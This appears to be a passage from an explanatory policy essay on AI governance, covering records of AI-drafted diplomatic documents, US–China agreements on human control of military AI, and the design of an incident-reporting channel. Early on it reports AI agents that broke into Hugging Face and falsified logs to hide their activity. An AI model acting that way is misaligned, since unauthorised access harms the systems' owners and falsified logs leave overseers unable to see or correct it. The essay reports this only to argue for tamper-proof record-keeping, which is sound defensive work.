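A useful record would include the request, the model's version, its answer, the changes people made and the name of the person who approved the result. If a false clause turned up in one letter, the ministry could search for other letters the same version had drafted. A record could also help the ministry prove that another government had hidden a command in a draft. Records don't prevent the first error, but they can help people find the next one sooner.

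According to VOA, the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A ministry should therefore store the records of an agent's activity on a separate system that the agent can't write to.

If the software keeps the record automatically, it takes almost no staff time. If officers have to fill in a two-minute form for each of 1,000 drafts a week, the forms take 33 hours, as much as the quick review in the earlier example. Keeping a record also puts secrets at risk, since a file of everything a minister has asked an AI would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Officials who expect a court or a parliamentary committee to read their questions may also ask less candid ones, or use a private chatbot that leaves no official record.

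### What the United States and China have agreed

The safeguards so far are ones a government can adopt alone. The most prominent attempt at a joint one began in 2023, when American and Chinese leaders discussed the dangers of AI at a summit near San Francisco. Talks followed in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), people who attended said the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally saw any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap.

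That November in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping nevertheless affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this more broadly as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. That broader version would rule out an AI system that classified satellite images and warned of an attack, whereas the leaders' statement would allow one as long as humans controlled the decision. The statement included no way to check whether either side was keeping to it.

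In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American text refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)", President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI. Officials on both sides seem to know they mean the same thing. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, so a reader who took the American wording literally might think the channel covered hardly any incidents.

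The Straits Times reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). According to published accounts, the governments have agreed to create the channel, but it is unclear whether anyone has used it yet.

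Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported a vaguer remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

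The promise of human involvement is weak unless the two sides define what involvement means. An officer who approves an AI's recommendation after seven seconds is involved, but may have no time to judge it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the duty officer had reasons to doubt the system and a few minutes to consider them. A rule that guaranteed officers both grounds for doubt and time to weigh them would be more useful, but it would also slow the response to a real attack, so neither military is likely to accept it easily.

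### What an incident channel would need

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The Medicare breach supports his point. A direct line between governments could have saved most of the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office, but it would not have shortened OpenAI's own 83-day delay unless the US government had known about the breach.

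The two sides would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert. Triolo suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country would probably qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's standard but not Chan's. If the threshold is too low, staff might receive several alerts a week and start to treat them as routine, but if it is too high, an alert might come only after a hospital has shut down.

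The receiving government would have to decide whether to believe the alert, since a state that had attacked a hospital on purpose could also claim it was an accident. An alert sent before the other side has noticed the breach is much more convincing than one sent after the victim has complained, because the sender gives up the chance that nobody would ever find out. An honest alert may also reveal what a country's most advanced models can do, and Triolo thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected such information.

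The channel and the understandings on weapons would not cover a mistranslated greeting or an odd clause in a draft agreement, but a diplomat who receives one can phone the other ministry and ask what it meant. The call takes a few minutes and may embarrass someone, but the other ministry can then correct the wording before anyone acts on it.
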